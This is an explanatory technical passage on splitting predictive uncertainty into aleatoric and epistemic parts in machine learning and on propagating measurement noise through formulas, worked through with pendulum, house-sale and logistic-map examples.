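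Young also tested deep ensembles, groups of networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement many researchers use to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In the version of the example with 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, the estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 after long training, because every network had learned the correct answer, that the odds were even. Their agreement showed that the training had worked but did not indicate that one observation at x = 1 would settle the question.

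*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also ties reducibility to the source of the data, but adds two more ingredients. Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision and a loss, a number that measures how bad each possible result would be. The uncertainty of a forecaster is the loss that they expect, by their own beliefs, when they take the action that looks best to them. With squared error as the loss, this is the variance. They then define

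reducible part = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited further data

and call the last term the irreducible part. To calculate it, one has to specify the loss, the learning method that turns data into predictions, and the policy that decides which data to collect.

Whether the straight line's error is reducible depends on the learning method. Someone who only fits straight lines keeps the error of 0.36 however many pendulums they measure, so it is irreducible for them, but someone training a neural network can reduce it. The data policy stops mattering only when the true process is among those the model considers, the forecaster updates exactly by the rules of probability, and the policy samples densely from the whole range of inputs. Young's training data fail the last condition because they all lie at x = 0.

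Young's measure, by contrast, takes the best result that any plan in the acquisition class can reach and assumes a forecaster who reasons perfectly, so it suits questions about what data could achieve. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe what will happen to a particular forecaster who follows a particular plan and may reason badly. They point out that nobody can observe the effect of unlimited data, and recommend estimating the effect of a finite amount, such as the next hundred cases. Even this requires a model to simulate the new cases, and the simulation is likely to become less accurate the further ahead it goes.

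### Training cases, timings and clocks

With a noisy stopwatch, whether the uncertainty can be reduced depends on what data the student may collect. In the first case, the student can only add more training pendulums, each timed once. Going from 90,000 pendulums to a million leaves the variance at 0.97, because no choice of model can change it.

Timing the same pendulum again does reduce the noise. Each reading is the true period plus a fresh error, and the average of n readings is the true period plus the average of n errors. If the errors are independent, a positive one is as likely to meet a negative one as another positive one, so the products of different errors average to zero. The variance of their sum is then n × s_u². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s_u²/n, and the standard deviation is

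s_u / √n

With n = 10, timing noise falls from 5% to 1.6%. If the differences between the five pendulums' true periods and 1.42 s shrink by the same factor, the variance of g among them drops from 0.97 to about 0.10.

Further progress is slow because the error falls only with the square root of the number of timings. Reaching 0.5% takes 100 timings with the same stopwatch, while ten timings with a clock that has 1% noise reduce the error to 0.3%. Better timing doesn't improve the student's single length reading, which has 2% noise. The student can reduce that noise only by measuring the string again or using a better ruler.

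A network that takes one timing cannot use the other nine, so the student has to average all ten or train a new network with ten inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding inputs tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Training on more pendulums then helps the student benefit from all ten timings, although it could not reduce the jitter in a single timing.

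The formula s_u/√n also assumes that the errors are independent. If the stopwatch always reads 1% too high, averaging ten readings leaves that error in place. This is the kind of dependence that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn about. An analyst who treats a constant offset as jitter will divide it by √10 and report too small an uncertainty. If the student knows only that the stopwatch may be off by a constant amount, with a standard uncertainty of 1%, the timing uncertainty after ten readings is √(1.6² + 1²) = 1.9%. After 100 readings it is 1.1%, and it never falls below 1%.

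With more training cases, though, the network can learn to correct for the offset, but not for the jitter. Suppose the same stopwatch timed all the training pendulums, and a better instrument measured the recorded values of g. The network then learns how readings that are 1% too high relate to the true g, so its predictions correct for the offset even if nobody has noticed it.

| What the student adds | Jitter, new at every reading | Constant offset of the stopwatch |
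|---|---|---|
| Training pendulums timed with the same stopwatch | Unchanged | Removed, if g comes from a better instrument |
| Timings of the same pendulum | Falls as 1/√n | Unchanged |
| Calibration of the stopwatch against a standard | Unchanged | Removed, up to the accuracy of the standard |

The correction works only for the original stopwatch. If the student replaces that stopwatch with one that reads 1% too low, the network still corrects for the old offset, so the period it uses is 2% too short.

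## Splitting a prediction's uncertainty into two numbers

A student who wants better estimates of g can train on more pendulums or buy a better stopwatch. Knowing how much of a prediction's uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric helps the student choose. Machine-learning researchers use one standard formula for numerical outcomes and another for classes. Both start from several models that fit the training data about equally well. The average of the uncertainties that the models individually predict counts as aleatoric, and the disagreement between the models counts as epistemic.

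### Numerical outcomes

The first formula is the rule for extra information from the previous section, with the extra information now being which model is right. Call that model θ. Then for a fixed input,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y given θ)] + Var(E[Y given θ])

The first term is the average of the models' variances, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew the right model. The second term is the variance of the models' means, which is zero when the means are all equal. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applies both this split and the one for classes to neural networks.

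Suppose three networks receive the reading of 0.5 m and 1.42 s, and each gives a mean and a standard deviation for g.

| Network | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance of mean from 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| B | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0 |
| C | 10.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Average | 9.8 | | 1.007 | 0.027 |

The aleatoric part is 1.007 and the epistemic part 0.027, which add up to a variance of 1.033. If these figures are right, more training pendulums could at best lower the standard deviation from 1.017 to 1.003 m/s², so the student should buy the stopwatch. (The formula divides by three because it treats the networks as the only candidates. Someone who regards them as a sample of many possible networks would divide by two and get 0.04.)

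### Classes

Variance is awkward for outcomes such as the species of a bird in a photograph, which have no numerical order. The usual measure there is entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is zero bits when the outcome is certain and one bit when p is ½. For a set of models, the total uncertainty is the entropy of their average probability, and the aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, which equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model.

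Suppose two models predict whether a house will sell within a month, and their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of that average, is one bit. The entropy of 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, and the entropy of 0.1 is the same by symmetry. The aleatoric part is the average of these two entropies, 0.47 bits, and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53. If both models instead give 0.5, the total is still one bit, but the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. The combined forecast is 50% in both cases, but the models disagree only in the first, and more data could settle that disagreement.

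The choice between variance and entropy affects the result. If we code a sale as 1 and no sale as 0 and use variances, each model has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the variance of their means is 0.16, so the aleatoric share is 36% instead of the 47% we get with entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* connects the choice to the loss, with squared error leading to variance and logarithmic loss, the usual one for training classifiers, leading to entropy. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that both splits are cases of one general law and argue that a forecaster's choice of model and loss determines the measure.

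### Where the models' numbers come from

An ordinary network gives one number for each input, with no variance. Kendall and Gal add a second output for the variance v next to the mean μ. They treat each recorded outcome y as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and train the network to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, this means minimising

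loss = (y − μ)²/(2v) + ½ ln v

The network can learn the right variance from the loss, without being given a target for it. For the five pendulums that share a reading, the best mean is 9.86 and the average squared error is 0.97. With that mean, a variance output of 0.25 gives an average loss of 1.25, an output of 4 gives 0.81, and an output of 0.97 gives 0.48. In general, if the average squared error is S, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance output v is −S/(2v²) + 1/(2v), which is zero at v = S.

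But S is the squared distance from the network's own mean, not the true one. If a poorly trained network predicts a mean of 10.50 for these pendulums, its best variance output is 1.38, and its bias of 0.41 counts as aleatoric. Similarly, straight lines fitted to the perfectly measured periods of a million pendulums would nearly coincide. Their epistemic part would be close to zero, and their error of 0.36 would appear as noise even though the data had none.

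The formula also gives less weight to errors on inputs with a large v. Kendall and Gal value this because it limits the damage from bad records, but the network also learns less from inputs it predicts to be noisy. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, note that this loss tends to underestimate the variance. They test a variant that multiplies each case's loss by a power of v, which restores some of the lost weight.

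One such network supplies only the aleatoric part. To estimate the epistemic part, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train five networks by default, each with different random starting parameters and a different random ordering of the data. All of them use the full training set, because giving each a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, made the results worse. The networks' disagreement therefore comes only from the randomness of training, not from which pendulums happened to be in the training set. A common shortcut is to train networks without a variance output and use the spread of their predictions as the whole uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this worse in a test with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, as the formula would suggest, because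 it leaves out the aleatoric term.

Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights (parameters). Training updates a prior distribution into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior acts as one model in the formula. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the posterior can be calculated exactly only for the simplest networks. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, often a separate normal distribution for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior step by step, which is more accurate but much slower.

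Dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. It switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training and is normally disabled during prediction. Kendall and Gal leave it on and run the network 50 times on the same image, getting a mean and a variance each time. They take the variance of the means as the epistemic part and the average of the variances as the aleatoric part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that this approximates a posterior when the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, because a posterior has to depend on the data.

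These methods usually assume that each model's outcomes follow a normal distribution. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) avoids this assumption by drawing many outputs from each of many sets of weights, a form of nested simulation. The variance among outputs from the same weights is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the averages for different weights is the epistemic uncertainty. A second network generates the weights. Training took 49 minutes on a set of CT scans, compared with 441 minutes for an ensemble of ten.

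Evidential regression needs only one network and one run. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances, instead of a single mean and variance. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) derives a simple relation for this case:

epistemic part = aleatoric part / κ

where κ is one of the outputs. It works like a number of observations, since averaging κ readings also divides the variance by κ. With an aleatoric part of 1.007, a κ of 38 would reproduce the 0.027 of the three networks above.

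This method's weakness is that a recorded outcome gives evidence only about the total uncertainty, not how it is split. An aleatoric part of 0.517 with κ = 1 also gives a total of 1.033, half of it epistemic, and can fit the training outcomes exactly as well, so something other than the fit has to determine κ. *Bayesian Evidential Deep Learning with PAC Regularization* (2019) argues more broadly that a network with fixed weights yields only the aleatoric part, because the epistemic term measures variation across weights. *Regression Prior Networks* instead treats the spread of possible means in the network's output as the epistemic part.

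The split can depend on the method used to estimate it. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori report that, on the same noisy curve, dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty within the training range, while a variational method called Flipout estimated it as zero, even for inputs outside that range. A later section compares such estimates with known values.

### Ignorance and disagreement

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question these measures in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, such as being largest for a learner who knows nothing, and check whether mutual information has them.

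Consider the probability that a house sells within a month. A learner who knows nothing might consider every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The average entropy over these values, which is the aleatoric part, is 0.72 bits. The total is one bit, so the epistemic part, measured by mutual information, is only 0.28 bits. A second learner knows that the probability is either 0 or 1 and considers the two equally plausible. The aleatoric part is then 0 and the epistemic part is the full bit. The second learner has ruled out every value in between, yet has the higher epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

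Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, use the second learner to show that researchers define "epistemic" uncertainty in incompatible ways. This learner's epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be if the term means how strongly the plausible models disagree, but close to zero if it means how many models are still plausible, because only two remain. Other researchers define it by how far the input lies from the training data, which the example doesn't give enough information to determine.

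Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics behind mutual information is correct. It measures how much of the uncertainty about the next outcome would disappear if the learner found out which model was right. For the second learner, all of it would disappear, and one sale would be enough to find out. The first learner would still be unsure about most houses, and would need many sales to find out which model was right. Even after a hundred, the estimated probability could have a standard deviation of 0.05. Mutual information does not measure how much data the learner would need, and the count of plausible models comes closer to measuring that.

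Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when the same spread of beliefs is centred on a different probability. Beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.04 bits, while beliefs spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0 give 0.07. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains this with an approximation. For two classes, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the models' probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average, and this divisor shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The change is reasonable under logarithmic loss, which penalizes an error in the probability more heavily near 0 or 1.

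Mutual information rises when beliefs spread out around the same average, contrary to a third complaint that it can fall. It equals total entropy minus average entropy, and the spread leaves the total unchanged but lowers the average because entropy is concave.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) recommends splitting the variance of each class label instead, and states that this avoids the violations. It does fix the problem with moving beliefs, because shifting a distribution leaves its variance unchanged, but the problem with ignorance remains. The learner who knows nothing has an epistemic variance of 0.083, while the one who has narrowed the probability down to 0 or 1 has 0.25. Any measure of disagreement will assign the second learner more epistemic uncertainty, so changing the formula can't settle the dispute, which is about the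 definition.

### With finite data, the aleatoric number is an estimate

The die from earlier in the report shows a six either one time in twelve or five times in twelve, and the player thinks both equally likely. The entropy of the next roll, six or not, is 0.41 bits in the first case and 0.98 bits in the second. The formula averages these to get an aleatoric part of 0.70 bits, which is wrong in both cases. A hundred rolls would reveal which case is true, and the aleatoric part would then move to the correct value, even though the die had not changed.

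The guess of 0.70 has the smallest expected squared error under the player's beliefs, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves this for the general case. But the guess may still be far from the truth, and any error in it carries over to the epistemic part, which is the total minus the guess. The paper also criticises a much-cited experiment by Kendall and Gal for encouraging the impression that such estimates are reliable. They trained a network to estimate distances in images, using a quarter, a half and all of a training set of 400. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. Other experiments did not reproduce this clean separation. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three out of four cases.

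The two estimates also tend to move together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of many methods by Mucsányi and others, which found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The estimates labelled aleatoric were about as good at detecting unfamiliar images as those labelled epistemic. Crude approximations could explain this, and Alamri and colleagues quote a 2026 paper by Sale and others that attributes the failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" rather than to the distinction itself. But better approximations would probably help only partly, because the calculation for the die was exact and still gave 0.70.

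Wimmer and colleagues go further and doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. They argue that for a learner who knows nothing, both the total and the epistemic part should be at their maximum. If both are on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even though the outcome may well be a fair coin toss. They suggest reading the total minus the epistemic part as a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. Their argument shows that the epistemic part can't be maximal under ignorance if the two parts must add up to the total. It does not refute the mutual-information formula, which gives the ignorant learner only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

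An inaccurate split can still help in deciding which cases to collect next. In the experiments that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports, choosing cases by mutual information led to better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. The paper explains that someone choosing the next few cases needs to know what those cases would teach the model, and mutual information estimates this more accurately than it estimates the long-run reduction. Kirchhof and colleagues also see a use for the two terms in choosing training data, and ask researchers to say which definition they are using.

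### Inputs unlike the training data

Neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part measures how far the models are from reality. Alamri and colleagues derive a third term for that distance, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the truth. If five networks all predict a mean of 10.50 for the usual reading, the epistemic part is zero, whatever the true mean is.

This matters most for inputs outside the training range. A reading of 0.5 m and 0.90 s implies a g of about 24 m/s², but the training pendulums stop at 15. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that a model should also report how probable such an input is. They call this domain uncertainty and want to combine it with the usual forecast in one joint distribution:

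p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x)

where x is the input and both factors are learned from the training data. The factor p(x) would be tiny for the reading of 0.90 s, even if all the networks gave the same confident answer.

Finding out which of M equally weighted networks is right can provide at most log₂ M bits of information, so the disagreement among five networks can never exceed 2.32 bits, however unusual the input is. This limit rarely matters in practice, because reaching it would require each network to be certain of a different class. The more serious problem is that the networks can confidently agree on a wrong answer, and adding more of them doesn't necessarily fix this.

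An experiment by Aldomà and colleagues supports this. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and tested them on a mixture in which 20% of the images were house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 photographs. Discarding the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty first worked worse than discarding those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty first. Weighting the networks' confidence by the true probability of each input worked much better, but the researchers could do this only because they had built the mixture themselves.

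In practice, p(x) would have to be estimated, which Aldomà and colleagues concede is very hard for images. Some generative models, which learn the distribution of their training images, assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. The estimate would be much easier for a pendulum with two readings. Aldomà and colleagues also concede that one can't tell from the joint distribution alone whether a low probability comes from noise, a poorly known model or an unusual input.

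## How noise in an input becomes error in the output

The networks in the last section had to infer the size of the noise from recorded outcomes. If we know the true function f and the size of the measurement noise, we can calculate the noise's effect. We hold the true input x fixed, let the reading W = x + U vary with the noise U, and calculate how far f(W) is from f(x). The next section takes up the reverse problem, in which a forecaster has one reading and doesn't know x.

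### The tangent rule

Over a short distance, a smooth curve is almost a straight line. If a reading misses the true input by u, the output therefore misses by about

f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ f′(x) × u

where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. Metrologists call this slope the sensitivity coefficient. It multiplies every error by the same number, so it also multiplies their standard deviation by its own size. The slope of g with respect to the period is −2g/T. For a half-metre pendulum with a true period of 1.42 s, this is −13.8 m/s² per second, and stopwatch noise of 0.071 s becomes a spread of 0.98 m/s² in g.

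With two noisy inputs, the output error is about c₁U₁ + c₂U₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the slopes with respect to each input while the other stays fixed. Its square is

c₁²U₁² + c₂²U₂² + 2c₁c₂U₁U₂

Now average over many measurements. The noise has a mean of zero, so the mean of U₁² is the variance s₁² and the mean of U₂² is s₂². The mean of U₁U₂ is the covariance, which is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign and zero if they are independent. This gives

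output variance ≈ c₁²s₁² + c₂²s₂² + 2c₁c₂ Cov(U₁, U₂)

Each additional input adds one squared term, plus one covariance term for every input it pairs with. JCGM's guide calls this rule the law of propagation of uncertainty.

The ruler and stopwatch errors are independent, so only the squared terms remain. The slope of g with respect to the length is g/L, or 19.6 m/s² per metre, so the ruler's noise of 0.01 m contributes 0.20 m/s². With the stopwatch's contribution of 0.98 m/s², the total error in g is √(0.98² + 0.20²) = 1.00 m/s².

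Leaving out a covariance can make the calculated uncertainty too small or too large. In an example from JCGM's guide, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. The squared terms alone give an uncertainty of √10 × 0.1 = 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. But all ten resistors inherit the same error from the standard, so the errors add up to 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. A shared error can also cancel. Piano calculates a length as the difference between two calliper readings, each with an independent uncertainty of 0.1 mm, and gets an uncertainty of 0.14 mm. If the only error were a constant shift in the scale, it would affect both readings equally and the difference would be exactly right.

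### An uncertainty budget for the pendulum

The calculation is shorter for formulas that only multiply, divide and take powers. Taking logarithms of the pendulum formula gives

ln g = ln 4π² + ln L − 2 ln T

A small change in ln T is the same as the relative change in T, so the sensitivity coefficients for relative errors are simply the exponents, 1 for the length and −2 for the period. With 2% noise in the length and 5% in the period,

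relative uncertainty of g = √((2%)² + (2 × 5%)²) = 10.2%

which is again 1.00 m/s². The factor of 2 matters a great deal, because the period enters as a square. Averaging ten timings reduces the timing noise to 1.6% and the uncertainty of g to 3.7%.

Metrologists list the separate terms in a table called an uncertainty budget. The one below shows how the relative sizes of the terms change as the student takes more timings.

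| Timings of the period | Length term | Timing term | Uncertainty of g | Length's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 10.2% | 4% |
| 10 | 2% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 29% |
| 25 | 2% | 2% | 2.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 2.2% | 80% |

A perfect ruler would lower the uncertainty only from 10.2% to 10% with one timing, but from 2.2% to 1% with a hundred. In Piano's budget for a 50 mm length, calibration accounts for 68% of the variance, scatter between repeated readings for 30% and the fineness of the scale for 2%, so an instrument with a finer scale would barely reduce the uncertainty.

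Instead of taking a hundred timings, the student can time ten swings in one run and divide by ten. If the noise comes from pressing the button slightly early or late, this also divides the noise by ten, to 0.5%. The uncertainty of g is then 2.2% after a single run. A sample laboratory report from UC Santa Barbara (2026) gives g = 9.59 ± 0.18 m/s², an uncertainty of 1.9%, so a handheld stopwatch can evidently reach this level. If 0.18 is a standard uncertainty, the accepted 9.8 is 1.2 standard uncertainties away, which is not unusual. The percentage uncertainty of the period doubles in g, so it can't have been more than about 0.9%.

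### Several outputs from the same readings

Many models have more than one output. The slopes then form a table, the Jacobian matrix J, with one row for each output and one column for each input. A second table, V_in, has the variances of the inputs on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The tangent rule becomes

V_out = J V_in Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. JCGM (2011), a supplement to the earlier guide, gives this formula and calls J the sensitivity matrix.

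Suppose the student also wants the top speed of the weight, v = 2πθL/T, where θ is the largest angle of the swing in radians, which we take as exactly known. In relative terms, the row for g is (1, −2) and the row for v is (1, −1). The input variances are 4 and 25, in squared percentage points, and the product of the matrices is

| | g | v |
|---|---|---|
| g | 104 | 54 |
| v | 54 | 29 |

The uncertainties are therefore √104 = 10.2% for g and √29 = 5.4% for v. The covariance of 54 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, although the two inputs were independent. Both outputs depend on the same stopwatch reading, so if one is too high, the other almost always is too.

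This covariance matters when a calculation uses both results. The height that the weight climbs is v²/(2g), with exponents 2 for v and −1 for g. Its variance is 4 × 29 + 104 − 2 × 2 × 54 = 4, which is an uncertainty of 2%. Without the covariance term, the variance would be 220 and the uncertainty 15%. The 2% figure is correct because v²/(2g) simplifies to θ²L/2, so the period drops out and only the 2% error in the length remains.

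The same calculation applies to neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions. The Jacobian of a chain is the product of the Jacobians of its functions, so one can carry the input noise forward one layer at a time. Das, Gjorgiev and Sansavini (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for digital twin-driven monitoring*, use a similar method in networks that diagnose faults in a Swiss power line. From a known mean and variance for each input, they calculate a mean and variance for every unit in every layer, treating each unit's value as normally distributed. They describe normality as the only approximation, but their method also treats the units in a layer as independent, and units that receive the same noisy input rarely have independent errors. If g and v were two such units, treating them as independent would give a height calculated in a later layer an uncertainty of 15%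 instead of 2%.

### What curvature adds

The tangent rule gives errors of the same size in both directions, but the pendulum formula doesn't. If the stopwatch reads 0.071 s too short, the formula gives 10.85 m/s², which is 1.06 too high. If it reads 0.071 s too long, the formula gives 8.88, which is 0.91 too low. Half the difference between the two results is 0.98, the same as the tangent rule gives, and JCGM's guide allows this shortcut for finding the spread without working out slopes. The average of the two results is 9.86, slightly above the 9.79 the formula gives without the timing error.

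The curve of g against T gets steeper towards short periods, so errors on that side have more effect. A second term in the approximation captures this:

f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)u + ½f″(x)u²

where f″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. When we average over the noise, the middle term vanishes because U has a mean of zero, while the mean of U² is s_u². The mean output is therefore off by

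½ f″(x) s_u²

For the pendulum, f″ = 6g/T², so the shift is 3g × (s_u/T)². With 5% timing noise, g comes out 0.75% too high on average. With 20% noise the shift is 12%, because it grows with the square of the noise.

At 20% noise, the second-order formula is becoming inaccurate, and further terms raise the bias to about 15%. This figure assumes that the student discards readings very close to zero, which normally distributed noise occasionally produces. If those readings are kept, the mean is infinite, because 1/T² grows without limit as T approaches zero.

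A bias of 0.75% is small beside the 10% spread of a single measurement, but it remains if the student calculates g from each timing and then averages the results. Only the random error falls, and after about 180 timings it is equal to the bias. Averaging the timings first reduces the noise before it enters the curved formula, so the bias shrinks too. With ten timings, the variance of the noise falls to a tenth, and the bias falls to 0.075%. In the University of Zurich's laboratory manual, students calculate g from the mean period.

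Curvature also changes the spread. For normal noise in one input, the next terms given in JCGM's guide add

(½ f″² + f′ f‴) s_u⁴

to the output variance, where f‴ is the third derivative. For the pendulum this raises the part of the uncertainty that comes from timing from 10% to 10.2% when the noise is 5%. When the noise is 20%, it raises that part from 40% to more than 50%.

The tangent rule fails at the bottom or top of a curve, where the slope is zero. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, it gives an output of zero with no spread. The actual output is U², so the mean error is s_u². For normal noise the mean of U⁴ is 3s_u⁴, so the variance of the output is 3s_u⁴ − s_u⁴ = 2s_u⁴ and its standard deviation is √2 × s_u².

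Instrument makers call a practical version of this case the cosine error. Someone measures the height of a column of liquid with a device that should stand upright but leans by a small angle β. The true height is the measured distance times cos β, and the cosine curve is flat at β = 0. If the device can lean only to the left or right, with a standard deviation of σ radians, JCGM's guide gives the relative error a mean of σ²/2 and a standard deviation of σ²/√2. When σ is equivalent to 1°, the measured height of a one-metre column is 0.15 mm too large on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22 mm. The device leans equally often to either side, but a lean in either direction makes the measured height too large, so random error in the input becomes partly systematic error in the output.

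The tangent rule is nevertheless the standard method in many fields. Bubel, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Cubature-based uncertainty estimation for nonlinear regression models*, consider it inaccurate for strongly nonlinear models and the higher derivatives needed to correct it often infeasible to compute. They study noise in the recorded outcomes used to fit a model, but their remedy, cubature, also works for noisy inputs. Cubature means running the model at a few chosen points and taking a weighted average of the results. For one input with normal noise, three points give the exact mean and variance of x²: x itself with a weight of 2/3, and x ± √3 × s_u with a weight of 1/6 each. At x = 0 the outputs are 0, 3s_u² and 3s_u². Their weighted mean is s_u², and the weighted mean of their squares is 3s_u⁴, which gives the correct variance of 2s_u⁴. A full grid of such points needs 3 runs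 for one input, 9 for two and 59,049 for ten, so Bubel and colleagues use sparser sets of points. Monte Carlo propagation, covered in a later section, draws its points at random and estimates the whole distribution of the output.

### Equal noise, unequal errors

The slope of a curve varies, so the same input noise produces a different spread of output error at different inputs. This uneven spread is called heteroscedasticity, and it occurs even if the instrument is equally precise everywhere.

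The pendulum's slope of −2g/T can be written as −g^1.5/(π√L). If a stopwatch had a constant jitter of 0.071 s across the whole range of Caldeira and Nord's simulated pendulums, the resulting error in g would therefore be largest for short pendulums in strong gravity.

| Pendulum | Period | Slope | Spread of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5 m/s², 0.8 m string | 2.51 s | −4.0 | 0.28 m/s² |
| g = 9.8 m/s², 0.5 m string | 1.42 s | −13.8 | 0.98 m/s² |
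| g = 15 m/s², 0.2 m string | 0.73 s | −41.4 | 2.9 m/s² |

The last spread is ten times the first. A single average error bar for all pendulums would be much too wide for the slow ones and much too narrow for the fast ones. If the noise were instead always 5% of the period, the spread would grow only in proportion to g.

Noise in an input causes little error where the output barely changes with that input. A swing of θ radians lengthens a pendulum's period by a factor of roughly 1 + θ²/16, so the period hardly depends on the angle when the angle is small. Misreading a 5° swing by 1° therefore changes the value of g, corrected for swing angle, by only 0.04%. At 60° the same mistake changes it by about 0.5%. Because a wide range of small angles gives nearly the same period, the period is a poor way to measure the angle of a small swing.

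A threshold is the extreme case, with a flat line on each side and a jump between them. Suppose a clinic treats every patient whose blood test reads above 7.0, and the test has a noise of s_u = 0.3. The output is yes or no, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the limit, and the tangent rule gives an error of zero for any other true value. But a patient with a true value of 6.7 gets treated 16% of the time, because that is how often the reading is more than one standard deviation too high. At 6.4 the chance is 2.3%, and just below 7.0 it is almost 50%, so the wrong decisions are concentrated near the limit.

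A patient at a distance d from the limit gets the wrong decision if noise moves the measured value toward the limit by more than d. Adding up the chances of this over all distances, on both sides of the limit, gives the average size of the noise, which is 0.8 × s_u for a normal distribution. The share of wrong decisions is therefore about 0.8 × s_u times the density of patients around the limit. If each interval of 0.1 near 7.0 contains 2% of the patients, the density is 0.2 per unit and the share is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.8%. Halving the noise would halve this share, as would moving the limit to a value with half as many patients around it.

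The instrument's noise can also change with time, which is a second reason for unequal errors. For such signals, Das and colleagues suggest a network that learns to predict its own output variance, like Kendall and Gal's, so that the user doesn't have to supply the noise of every input in advance.

### Errors that grow with every step

So far the noise has passed through f once. A weather forecast passes it through thousands of times, because the program calculates the air's state a few minutes ahead and uses each result as its next input. The tangent rule then multiplies the slopes of all the steps together, so errors die out if the typical slope is below 1 and grow exponentially if it is above 1.

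The simplest example is the map that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by 4x(1 − x). Its slope is 4 − 8x, which lies anywhere between −4 and 4, so a single step can enlarge an error fourfold or almost erase it. To find the typical effect, write x as sin²φ for some angle φ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ)

so each step doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. The error in x follows the same pattern on average. An error of one part in a million should therefore grow to about the size of the whole range after 20 steps, as 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

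The table follows two starting values that differ by one millionth.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The error grows unevenly. In the first five steps, the slopes multiply it by 1.6, 2.7, 0.3, 4.0 and 3.8, for a total factor of about 20. Steady doubling would give a factor of 32.

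Better instruments help much less with the map than with the pendulum. Halving the timing noise of a pendulum halves its contribution to the error in g, whereas halving the starting error in the map delays the same failure by only one step. Making the reading a thousand times more accurate, with an error of one part in a billion, extends the useful prediction from about 20 steps to about 30.

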